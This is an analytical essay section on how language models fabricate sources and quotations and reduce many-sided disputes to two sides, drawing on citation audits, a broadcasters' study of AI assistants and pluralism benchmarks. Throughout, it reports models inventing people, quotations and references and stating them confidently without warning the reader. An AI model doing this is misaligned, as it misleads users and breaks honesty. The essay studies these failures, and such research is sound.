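Fabrication means naming a proponent, quotation or source that does not exist. If an essay puts a city's tenants' union on the wrong side, a reader can check with the union, but there is nobody to ask if the union is invented. Fabrication in a balanced essay suggests that the writer did not know who was on each side. A language model that fabricates may still understand the positions, since people can understand a position well without being able to name anyone who holds it.

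### Four forms of fabrication

Fabrications differ in how much the model has made up. From most to least:

1. An invented person. The essay names a housing economist who has never existed.
2. An invented quotation. The mayor is real, but she never said the words in quotation marks.
3. An invented publication under a real name. The economist exists, but she did not write the book that the essay credits to her.
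4. A real source that does not contain the claim. The essay cites a genuine article on rents to show that caps reduce construction, and the article doesn't mention construction.

The fourth form falls outside the strict definition because the source exists, but it belongs here because the support is still made up. If the source mentions the claim only to reject it, the error is misattribution. The fourth form is also the slowest to check. A library database will quickly show whether a source exists, but somebody has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

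One reference can combine several forms of error. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), Niimi describes asking GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases. The model returned a neatly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist. Some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal name came from separate real publications, while the rest of the title and the page numbers were invented.

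### "Some critics argue"

Many balanced essays don't name the people whose arguments they present. The rent control essay credits its arguments to "supporters" and "critics," and other essays use phrases like "some critics argue." Such a claim is almost impossible to refute, because it is true if any two critics have made the argument, and a reader would have to check every critic to prove it false.

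The phrase "some critics" can hide the fact that nobody holds the position. A writer can also use it honestly when they know the argument but not who made it. A model trained to stop inventing names might use the phrase more often. Its essays would contain fewer fabrications, but the training would not have added any knowledge of the dispute.

When an essay doesn't name an argument's proponent, a partial check is whether anyone has made the argument. Kim and colleagues matched most of the models' main arguments in the *Times* debates to a human writer's, so those pass. The rest were not necessarily invented, since each debate had only about five human essays to compare them with.

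### Why the form could produce invented names

News reports and school essays about a dispute often name somebody on each side, such as an economist who opposes a rent cap and an organizer who supports it. A model that has learned this form may write "opponents, including the economist" and then have to continue the sentence. If its training text strongly links one economist with that position, that economist's name is the most likely continuation. Otherwise, the model may still write a name, probably one that sounds plausible for an economist with that view.

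In a test by members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, the AI search service Perplexity answered a question about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, England. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reproduces part of the answer. The answer quoted the workers' union as calling the proposed changes an "assault on wages and working conditions." It also quoted a council spokesperson on what the council had done to support its employees. Neither quotation was in the articles that the answer cited, and both appear to be made up. A third quotation, from the union's general secretary, reworded something she really had said. The answer did put the union and the council on the correct sides of the dispute.

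For this study, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant problem with it. The rate was 4 percent for Copilot and 20 percent for Gemini. These figures include altered and misattributed quotations, so the share of invented ones must be lower. In one case, ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair," but a minister had said it.

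If the essay's form produces the error, models should fabricate more for the side with few real defenders, even on topics they know well. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about smoking and lung cancer, and could name plenty of researchers who helped to show the link. But if the essay also needs a present-day scientist who denies the link, there is almost nobody to name. Genre imitation predicts that the model will often invent one. Modeled disagreement predicts that the model will write that hardly any specialist holds this view, or will name the tobacco companies that used to promote it.

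Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. The nearest studies compare familiar topics with obscure ones, and a model may fabricate more on an obscure topic only because its training data contains less about it. A proper test would compare the two sides of one topic and separate views with few defenders from views whose defenders are little known. The biologist Peter Duesberg, for example, became famous for denying that HIV causes AIDS, so a model can name a defender of that view without inventing anybody. If a researcher asked for five defenders, the model would have to name some less famous ones, report that it could not, or make them up.

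### References from memory

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared topics within one field. They asked GPT-4o to review the research on three mental disorders, with at least 20 citations in each review, and then searched for every cited work. The share of citations that were fabricated was:

- 6 percent (4 of 68) for major depression, which is widely known and heavily studied;
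- 28 percent (17 of 60) for binge eating disorder, which is less familiar;
- 29 percent (14 of 48) for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, which has received the least research.

GPT-4o wrote two reviews of each disorder, a general one and one on digital treatments. For binge eating disorder, the fabrication rate was 17 percent in the general review and 46 percent in the one on digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, the rate fell from 32 to 24 percent. Because there was only one review for each combination of disorder and topic, chance could account for differences like these. The gap between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing because it appeared in both kinds of review.

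The study varied the topic but not the side of a dispute, so it does not test the prediction about smoking. It supports the simpler idea that models invent more on topics with less training data.

In a much larger audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. The models gave 69,557 references, and Naser's software searched for each one in three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5-mini's share was far lower than the older GPT-4o-mini's 45.3 percent, but Haiku 4.5's was higher than Haiku 3.5's 48.8 percent.

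These rates are somewhat too high because the software counted a reference as fabricated unless it found a close match. A second model searched the web for some of the references and found 8 of the 75 that the software had scored as "no match". It also confirmed 71 of 75 near misses, which the published rates count as fabrications.

All ten models did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones. Naser reports error rates of 74.1 and 55.0 percent, respectively. Both are well above the overall rate of about 42 percent, so they may cover only some of the prompts. The difference makes sense in any case, because other texts mention foundational works more often than new ones.

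Naser also asked the models the same questions without requesting references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a reference that the software could detect, and Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication. This fits the idea that models invent names when the type of text calls for them. But the software looked only for formal references, with details like a year, a journal or an identifier, so it would have missed a sentence that credited an argument to an invented economist. Balanced essays are more likely to contain sentences like that than a formal list of references.

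### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references have reached the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against databases of published work. Some genuine references fail to match because they contain typing errors or aren't listed in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase above the failure rate from before language models became popular.

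The failure rate was stable until late 2022, then rose. By August 2025, the excess over the earlier rate ranged from 0.21 percent of references in a collection of biology preprints to 1.91 percent in SSRN, a collection of papers in social science, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections in the study would have gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. The method cannot show which references a model invented, but papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more references that matched nothing.

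Estimates of the scale differ widely. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* identified 4,046 fabricated references in more than 2.4 million biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that number for biomedical journal articles in August 2025 alone. The figures probably differ partly because the *Lancet* audit counted references it had identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from the rise in failures.

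The people who wrote these papers could have removed invented references before publishing, so neither study measures how often models produce them. In one of the four collections, names on the unmatched references were 22.2 percent less likely than usual to belong to any known researcher, so models seem to have invented some of the people along with the titles. The real researchers named on unmatched references had 68.8 percent more publications than those named on comparable genuine references, so the third form, a made-up work under a real name, tends to use the names of prominent people.

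A model that has to name someone in a field will most easily produce a name it has often seen there. In a balanced essay, it might credit every free-market argument to Milton Friedman. It would then occasionally credit a famous economist with a paper he never wrote, although he did hold the view in it.

### Missing names or a missing model

In 1632 Galileo published a dialogue on whether the Earth moves around the Sun. He invented a philosopher called Simplicio to defend the traditional view that it doesn't. He named the other two speakers after dead friends and made up what they said. His readers knew the conversation was fiction, whereas readers of a balanced essay expect the people in it to be real. But inventing Simplicio doesn't show that Galileo failed to understand the other side. He knew the dispute as well as anyone alive, and many of Simplicio's arguments were ones that real philosophers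 used.

People often understand a position without being able to name its defenders, so an invented name does not by itself show that a language model is imitating rather than understanding. Plenty of readers could explain why some economists think rent caps reduce construction, but could not name one who has said so. If an exam required a name, they would have to guess or leave a blank. A language model differs mainly in that it often guesses without warning the reader. Training on human ratings may encourage this because, as Niimi notes, it can penalize a model for answering "I don't know" and reward it for a confident reply.

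Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, provide the best evidence that a name can be missing from a model's answer without being missing from the model. They chose 9,108 papers from eight sciences, ranging from papers that nobody had cited to some with thousands of citations. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received each paper's title and year and had to list its authors. The error rate for a paper was:

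error rate = (wrong names + missing names) ÷ (right names + wrong names + missing names)

Suppose a paper has three authors, and the model lists three people, one of them correctly. That gives one right name, two wrong names and two missing ones, so the error rate is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate was above 0.98 for all three models. For the most cited papers, the average was about 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude.

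The researchers then gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice version of the task, with the correct list of authors and three lists from other papers in the same field. Even for the papers with at most two citations, whose authors it had almost never managed to name, GPT-4o scored 79 percent on a scale where guessing scores 0. With the usual correction for guessing, this means it chose the correct list about 84 percent of the time.

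A test-taker can sometimes pick the right list without remembering the paper, for example because the names suggest a country where people study that subject. Zhong and colleagues therefore made the wrong lists harder to rule out. When each wrong list differed from the right one by a single name, the score hardly changed, but the right list may have stood out as the one most like all the others. When the substituted name belonged to someone who had worked with the first author, the score dropped but stayed well above chance. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o had stored some information about who wrote these papers.

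The internal activity of two smaller open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, also reflected how well known a paper was. Before either model wrote the first word of its answer, a simple statistical tool could estimate the paper's citation count from this activity far better than from the title alone. The estimate accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between papers. So the models had information that could have indicated when they were likely to get the authors wrong, but the prompt required a list of names and offered no way to decline. It is unclear how many of the invented names would disappear if the models could answer "unknown". The models also padded short lists, giving an average of 2.5 names for single-author papers, 2.3 of them wrong.

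In Niimi's study, GPT-4.1 listed 100 computer science papers, of which 15 were entirely correct, 68 existed but had some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. It was right most often about titles and first authors, and least often about publication years. These results seem to contradict the idea that models fail to recall names, but the model chose the papers itself and mostly chose famous ones, with a median of 818 citations, so it is not surprising that it knew who wrote them. It is less likely to know the names of lesser-known authors, and a side with few defenders may have only those.

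Zhong and colleagues tested whether models can identify who wrote a paper, which is different from understanding what the authors believe. If an essay credits the warning about construction to an economist who doesn't exist, a researcher can leave out the name and ask the earlier question about exempting new buildings. A model that answers well understood the position and lacked only a name, while one that fails also lacked some understanding of the position.

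Fabrication is stronger evidence when the model invents the position as well as its proponents. If a model writes that a group of tenants opposes the rent cap because it would make rents too low, and no such group has ever existed, the model has added a side to the dispute and is wrong about who disagrees with whom.

A test using the two villages and their footbridge could rule out forgotten names as the cause. The model would be given the minutes of a meeting, with the name of everybody who spoke, all of them in favor of a toll. It would also be given an unsigned leaflet that argues against the toll, and asked to write an essay on the dispute. A writer who keeps track of who said what will report the leaflet's argument and mention that nobody signed it. If the model credits the argument to a retired teacher named Martha, it hasn't forgotten a name, because the full record was in the prompt,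 and this would be good evidence that it invented her to fit the form of a balanced essay.

### What search tools change

Many AI products now search the web or a database before they answer. The model can then copy names and references from the search results instead of producing them from memory. This should make invented sources rarer, but the model still has to match each source to the right claim.

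Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, studied this with unsolved questions in biomedicine. The models could search ten collections, including PubMed, the main index of medical articles. Jeong audited 4,863 citations from three of the models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4). Only about 0.7 percent had an identifier, such as a PubMed number, that didn't lead to a record. The rate for GLM-5.1 was about 15 percent, much higher than for the other two, mainly because it gave clinical trial registration numbers from memory.

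Far more citations led to a real paper that did not support the claim. These made up 15.9 percent of the citations that existed when GLM-5.1 was the judge, and 10.6 percent when Claude Opus 4.7 was. No medical experts have checked the judgments, and a preliminary check by people without medical training found fewer errors. In one example, a model correctly reported that a Covid vaccine was about 91 percent effective and named the right trial, but gave the PubMed number of a study about eyes.

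That example suggests that some invented references went unnoticed among the real ones. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a made-up number will often belong to a real article. Linardon and colleagues found the same problem with the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles. Of 33 identifiers that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references, 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Checking only that an identifier works will therefore miss many invented references.

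Search may not explain the difference between Jeong's 0.7 percent and Naser's 11.4 to 56.8 percent, because the two studies used different models and subjects. Naser's software also looked for a matching title, while Jeong's looked only for an identifier that led to a record. Nobody seems to have compared the references that the same models give with and without search. Models that have search tools also don't always use them. On one set of harder questions, DeepSeek-V4 answered without searching 62 percent of the time.

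Invented quotations seem harder to fix. The assistants in the EBU study cited web pages in most of their answers, but some still made up quotations, as in the answer about the Birmingham strike. A model can easily copy a title from a search result, but to quote somebody accurately it has to reproduce a particular sentence from the page.

Genuine references in an essay may therefore be better evidence about the software around the model than about the model itself. A program can search for "economist opposes rent control" and pass on the first name it finds. It can also delete every reference that is missing from a database. Naser found an even simpler filter, keeping only the works that at least three different models name, and 95.6 percent of those were real. These steps would clean up the references without improving the model's grasp of the dispute. With their help, a model that only imitates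 balanced essays could produce genuine references, so such references are very weak evidence against imitation.

### How often people get sources wrong

Human authors also cite sources that do not support their claims. Medical researchers have studied this since the 1980s and call it "quotation error," although the claims are usually paraphrased, not quoted. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 such claims against their sources. It estimates that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way and that 8.0 percent were seriously wrong, usually because the source did not support the claim at all. In one early study, authors stated that short-term memory is intact in a particular brain disorder and cited works that never mentioned the disorder. The articles in these studies appeared between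 1984 and 2022, so language models can't explain the errors, and the error rate did not improve over that period.

Earlier estimates were higher. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), Jergas and Baethge put the total at 25.4 percent. In *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (2017), Mogull objected that most studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although an article may cite the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas allowed for this, the studies behind their 2015 estimate gave 17.0 percent.

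The models' rate of 10.6 to 15.9 percent in *OpenBioRQ* is most comparable to the 8.0 percent rate of serious errors by humans. The models appear to do somewhat worse, but the human studies varied widely, and people judged the human claims while other models judged the models' claims. A doctor who cites the wrong article usually still understands the treatment, so when a balanced essay cites a real source that does not contain the claim, that is little evidence of imitation.

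Invented people and publications are different, because authors rarely made them up before language models existed. Before 2023, most of the references that Zhao and colleagues could not match had formatting problems or cited works missing from the databases. One notorious exception is Stephen Glass, a reporter for *The New Republic* in the 1990s, who invented people, quotations and even a software company because his stories needed them. He did it to deceive his editors, and nobody concluded that he could not understand the subjects he wrote about.

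An invented reference is therefore a good sign that a language model helped write a text. It is a much weaker sign that the model was imitating the genre, because a model that understood the dispute could make the same mistake if it knew the arguments better than the names and was writing in a form that requires a name. How often such a model would invent a reference is unknown, so the likelihood ratio has no known denominator. The rate among human writers can't be used as an estimate, because a person who forgets a name can leave it out.

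## Many positions reduced to two

Two-sided reduction presents a dispute among three or more camps as a dispute between two. This makes the dispute look smaller than it is, whereas inventing a camp makes it look larger. The rent control essay groups two camps together as "critics" and leaves out the people who expect a cap to reduce building but support it anyway.

A model imitating the genre could easily make this error, because the form has one place for supporters, one for critics, and none for anyone else. But people divided disputes into two sides long before language models existed, often for good reasons.

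### How positions go missing

Normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong, is a useful example because its main camps have names. Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Deontologists think that some actions, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even if they would have the best results. Virtue ethicists begin with character and ask what an honest, brave and fair person would do. Each camp has a large share of supporters in the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers.

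An essay can omit a position entirely. Classroom discussions often contrast consequentialism with deontology by asking whether to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. An essay built on that contrast may never mention virtue ethics, so its readers won't learn that many philosophers would start with a different question.

Merging puts two camps under one label and combines their arguments. For example, "critics of consequentialism" include both deontologists and virtue ethicists. Suppose an essay says these critics believe both that morality consists of strict duties and that no set of rules can replace good judgment. Many deontologists would accept the first claim and many virtue ethicists the second, but hardly anyone holds both.

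Flattening puts every position in a dispute on a single line, even when the dispute is about several questions. Some consequentialists think people should follow strict rules in daily life, because things usually go badly when everyone calculates the consequences for themselves. They agree with other consequentialists about what makes an action right, and with deontologists about how to behave day to day. A line running from "results" to "rules" would put them in the middle, wrongly suggesting that they half believe each theory.

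Opinions in ordinary arguments also often vary along more than one dimension. *On the Complexity of Opinions and Online Discussions* (2018) analyzed one day of discussions on Yahoo's news, finance and sports services. About 25 percent fitted a model with one dimension, about 60 percent needed two, and the rest needed more. These figures suggest that an essay with a single for-and-against axis would misdescribe most of these discussions, although they don't show how many camps there were, since people can form several groups along one dimension.

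### When two sides are enough

If a user asks for the pros and cons of a rent cap, two lists are the right answer. Each reason for or against the cap belongs in one of them, even if people hold more than two positions on the cap.

A vote can also have only two options. The 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union offered "remain" and "leave," so an essay on how to vote could fairly have two sides. An essay on what Britain should do after the vote would have needed more. In March 2019 the House of Commons voted on eight different plans in one evening and rejected all of them. Presenting that dispute as Leave against Remain would have hidden the disagreement over plans that kept Parliament stuck.

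A writer can also acknowledge that an essay leaves some views out. "The two most common views are" is a fair simplification if it's true, because it implies that there are others.

### Coverage and validity

Two measures help to show what an essay has lost. Coverage is the share of real positions that the essay includes, and validity is the share of its positions that somebody really holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models represent disagreement, give formulas that amount to:

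coverage = real positions in the essay ÷ all real positions

validity = real positions in the essay ÷ all positions in the essay

For the ethics example, take the three theories as the full list of real positions. Here is how four invented essays would score:

| Essay | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Describes consequentialism and deontology | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Describes consequentialism and a merged camp of critics that nobody belongs to | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
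| Describes all three theories | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
| Describes all three theories and three invented ones | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |

Omitting a camp lowers only coverage, while merging two camps lowers both coverage and validity. The last essay shows why coverage is not enough by itself. A model could cover almost any dispute by listing every position it can think of, but a reader could not tell which ones have real supporters. Validity is not enough by itself either, because an essay that describes only one real position scores 1 on validity.

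Wu and Bodhwani add that paraphrases must not count as separate positions. Otherwise an essay could raise its validity by describing consequentialism three times in different words.

The coverage and validity scores don't detect flattening. An essay could describe all three theories correctly and get perfect scores on both, but still place the theories on one line, with virtue ethics as a compromise between the other two, although virtue ethicists do not think of their view that way.

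An essay can also include every argument without showing which ones go together. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found something like this in book reviews. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a range of people, its reviews covered 98 percent of the topics human reviewers discussed. But every model in the study covered a considerably smaller share of whole perspectives. A balanced essay has the same problem if it mentions results, duties and character but never connects them to the people who care about each.

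Raising coverage can lower validity. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured close equivalents of the two on creative tasks. In one task, five small open models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. Making the models' choice of words more random raised their average coverage of human answers from 0.21 to 0.50, but lowered the share of their answers that resembled at least one human answer from 0.97 to 0.92.

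A second group of people scored 0.89 on coverage and only 0.90 on the equivalent of validity. About one in ten of their answers resembled no answer from the first group, although real people had given them. So a position in an essay may be real even if it matches nothing on a researcher's list.

### What OvertonBench measures

The Overton window is the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate at a given time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) borrowed the name for "Overton pluralistic" models, which present a spectrum of reasonable answers instead of choosing one. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues introduced OvertonBench, which tests how much of that spectrum a model covers.

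The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were on political issues and the rest were on subjects like religion, work and family. Each person answered three of the questions in their own words and voted on whether they agreed with other people's answers. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented their own view. The researchers grouped people by their votes and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4, meaning "mostly represented."

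One question was whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights." The wording offers two options, but the votes produced six viewpoints. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5 percent accepted some regulation while affirming gun rights. The remaining third held the other four viewpoints.

OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints, so its coverage was 0.33. About 66 percent of participants held those two viewpoints, so its score was 0.66 when the researchers weighted each viewpoint by its number of supporters. The other seven models covered none.

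OvertonBench measures whether people feel represented, which is a higher standard than whether the essay includes their position. An answer can therefore score zero even if it mentions real positions. A supporter of stricter laws might read an accurate sentence about their view, followed by an equally long one about the opposing view, and rate the answer 3.

On a question about carbon emissions, o4-mini satisfied only the group that wanted regulation, about 80 percent of participants. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only a group of about 5 percent, who wanted climate policy balanced against the economy. Balanced answers may sometimes appeal most to people who already hold a balanced view.

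Across all 60 questions, the models' average coverage, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters raised the overall average from 0.39 to 0.48. A model that always covered only the largest group would have had a weighted score of 0.52, which only DeepSeek V3 exceeded. Even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, coverage was only 0.69.

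### Whether the scores show two-sided answers

An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.169, and one that covered exactly two would have scored about 0.34, not far below the models' average of 0.39. These figures suggest, but don't establish, that the models usually present two sides.

The models did not cover a fixed number of viewpoints on every question. If they had always covered two, coverage would have dropped from 0.5 on questions with four viewpoints to 0.125 on questions with sixteen. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found only a weak correlation between coverage and the number of viewpoints, averaging −0.17. On free speech, Llama 3.3 covered eight of the sixteen viewpoints.

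This doesn't prove that Llama 3.3's answer described eight positions, because one passage could satisfy several groups. Many of the groups had similar views, and their members approved of 49 percent of the statements written by people in other groups.

Some viewpoints were also held by very few participants. On a question about gay conversion therapy, three of the models covered only two of the thirteen viewpoints, but 82 percent of participants held one of those two. Each further viewpoint that the other models covered added about 1.6 percentage points, or one person out of roughly 60. A short essay that left out a position held by one participant would hardly be misleading. The weighted scores are therefore more useful for judging balanced essays, although weighting can hide the omission of a small group with a distinctive argument.

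The eight models are old as of October 2026. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also estimated scores for three newer ones on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would have rated them. Grok 4 scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, both below o4-mini's 0.36, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest score of all eleven at 0.19. The newer models were not consistently better, but their scores are predictions, and the prediction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the original eight, was 0.10 too high.

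No well-known study seems to have measured the reduction to two sides directly, by counting the camps in many balanced essays and comparing them with the camps in each dispute, though one may exist. The closest is *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which asks models to count the distinct opinions in a text. The models tended to count too many. This suggests that a model that writes a two-sided essay may still be able to recognize more than two positions, but counting opinions in a supplied text is a different task from recalling the camps in a dispute.

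### Who decides which positions count

Coverage depends on the list of real positions, which someone has to draw up. Researchers on Overton pluralism usually call an answer "reasonable" if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. These conditions can give different lists, because a proposal that five housing economists support after careful study might have little public support, and a popular misconception might have no good evidence behind it.

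OvertonBench leaves the decision to the public, which makes sense for questions about values. But all its participants lived in the United States, so a position on health care that is common in Britain and rare in America might never appear. For a dispute among specialists, such as the one over normative ethics, a public survey would also miss positions most people have never heard of.

Another approach is to collect positions from existing discussions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, which uses about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and everyday moral conflicts. Software breaks the comments into single opinions and groups similar ones. A language model then checks which groups another model's answers include. The researchers calculate precision and recall, which correspond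 to validity and coverage.

When users revealed their own opinions, the models covered fewer of the others. This is useful evidence about how models reduce many positions to two, because the dispute itself had not changed. The models could produce the missing opinions for a neutral user, so omitting them was a failure of performance rather than of competence.

PluralEval's lists have weaknesses too. Reviewers of the paper pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and that two of the opinion groups might be paraphrases of each other. One also objected that a model got credit for opinions spread over several answers, although a user normally reads only one. When Mundada and colleagues checked 100 of the automated matches, the matching model agreed with human raters on 80. In most of the disagreements, the matching model was too lenient and accepted a subtly different opinion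 on the same topic. This would tend to hide merged camps, since a vague description of "critics" could count as a match for several of them.

### Training models to cover more positions

If developers want wider coverage, they can reward it directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with small open models. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model toward answers that score well. The score was the sum of three parts:

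- coverage, the share of perspectives on a reference list that the answer matched;
- uniqueness, the share of the answer's perspectives that were not repeats of one another;
- format, a smaller reward for a fixed layout in which each perspective begins "In the perspective of."

The trained models did much better on a test of how well their answers expressed the perspectives on the list. Before training, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters averaged 16.6 out of 100, or 27.2 when the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 without that request. It also outscored GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with about seven times as many parameters.

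None of the three parts of the reward penalizes a perspective that nobody holds. Suppose an answer gives five distinct perspectives and four of them match a list of five, so coverage and validity are both 0.8. Adding five more distinct, invented perspectives would leave coverage at 0.8 and uniqueness at 1 but cut validity to 0.4. The model would lose no reward, and each extra guess might match something on the list. A separate penalty for moving too far from the original model may limit this, but it isn't aimed at invented perspectives.

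Language models also generated most of the reference lists. In an earlier project, a model generated the perspectives and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues then used another model to add more to any list with fewer than five. High coverage therefore shows that the trained model can reproduce perspectives that people found acceptable, but it doesn't show that the model knows which people hold which views.

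A model trained this way might write essays with six camps instead of two, each introduced in the same words. This would fix the omissions, but the model could still be imitating the genre. The number of camps in an essay is therefore poor evidence of either imitation or understanding. For example, textbooks on normative ethics usually list all three theories, so a model that only imitated those textbooks would also list three.

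### Reasons a writer might stop at two

An essay with only two camps can be taken as evidence that the model was imitating a two-sided format, because a model that represented who disagrees with whom would also mention the other important camps. But writers who know about the other camps can have several reasons to leave them out.

An essay may present only two sides because of how the question was worded. A person who answers the gun control question by discussing stricter laws and gun rights has followed its wording. A researcher can check for this by asking "What should the government do about guns?" instead. If the answer describes more than two positions, the two sides came from the original question's wording.

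Length also affects how many positions an essay includes. The rent control essay has four sentences, and separating its two groups of critics would take at least one more. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training shifted them toward longer answers, each combining information that the original model had spread across several answers. The number of positions in one answer therefore depends partly on how much the developer has trained the model to write.

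The texts a model learned from may already have reduced the dispute to two sides. Debate websites like ProCon file every argument under "pro" or "con," and a model that learned about a topic mainly from such pages may have encountered few texts that separate the critics into camps. This does not rule out imitation, but it makes the error less informative, because a person who had read only those pages and understood them well would also describe two sides.

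Researchers and developers also often judge answers by schemes that allow for only two sides. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a model labeled each answer "yes," "no," "both" or "other," so the best label a balanced answer could get was "both." Stray and colleagues' survey of approval likewise gave every issue two sides. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that when Meta released Llama 4, it said its goal was for the model to be able to articulate "both sides of a contentious issue." Training toward this goal does not reward a model for describing a third side.

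Pluralism and neutrality may conflict. Among the seven models that appeared in both OvertonBench and an earlier study of political slant, those that people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, this could easily be chance. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which is that a vague, centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out the views that some readers would object to.

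Researchers who study disagreement know that many disputes have more than two sides, but in these schemes they still code answers as "yes," "no" or "both" to keep the work manageable. Teachers and newspaper editors simplify disputes for similar reasons. Nobody seems to have measured how often well-informed writers reduce a dispute to two sides, but they probably do it often, which would keep the likelihood ratio for a simple omission close to 1.

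Merging positions is stronger evidence of imitation without understanding when the result makes no sense. A writer in a hurry might call deontologists and virtue ethicists "critics" and give each group's objection in turn. But a writer who understood the objections would be much less likely to combine them into one theory that says both that morality is a set of strict duties and that rules can't replace judgment. A model that does this has probably learned what critics say without learning which critics say it.

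### Asking for the missing camps

A better test is to ask the model about the camps that its essay left out. Kim and colleagues found that models produce more arguments when asked for variety, which suggests that they can often name some of these camps. Naming them is only part of the test, because "A third group argues" is also a familiar phrase that a model can add without changing the rest of the essay.

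Suppose the model has written the rent control essay, and a researcher asks whether the dispute includes anyone besides the supporters and critics it described. The model names people who want the city to build and own housing instead of capping private rents. The researcher then asks it to revise the essay to include them. A consistent revision would have to change several things:

- "Both sides raise legitimate concerns" can't stay, because there are now at least three sides.
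- The new camp also criticizes the cap, so "critics" needs a more specific label.
- The ending, which weighs stability against supply, has to change, because this camp claims that public housing would provide both.
- The other camps need a response to public housing. People who want landlord and tenant to settle the price will probably object to it, while some supporters of the cap will want both policies.

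A writer who understands the camps' reasons would make most of these changes, since each follows from what the new camp wants. A writer imitating the genre would add a sentence or paragraph in the middle and keep the old ending. If the model names the camp and revises consistently, the original omission was almost certainly a choice or a habit. If it names the camp but leaves the rest of the essay alone, it has information about the camp but has not used it to work out how the dispute changes. A model that cannot name the camp may just lack information about housing policy.

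Asking about missing camps implies that there are some, so the question itself may push the model to invent one. The researcher should therefore ask the same question about disputes that really have only two sides. The example of the two villages and their footbridge would work well, because the prompt describes everyone involved. If the model adds a third side there, it is responding to the question rather than the dispute, and its third camp on rent control would deserve less credit.

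## How well the patterns separate the two explanations

An essay may show several of the five patterns at once, and a reader needs to know how much weight to give each. Nobody seems to have measured a likelihood ratio for any of them.

To measure the ratio for misattribution, a researcher would need one set of essays known to come from genre imitation and another known to come from modeled disagreement. Suppose each set has 200 essays, and readers find a misattributed argument in 60 of the imitated essays and 20 of the modeled ones. The ratio is 30 percent ÷ 10 percent, or 3. Even with 400 essays, sampling error means the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.9 to 4.8. The two sets would also need to match in topic, length and prompt.

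Nobody has such sets, and researchers can't create them by sorting essays according to their faults. If every essay with a misattributed argument went into the imitated set, the ratio would be infinite only because the sorting left none in the other set.

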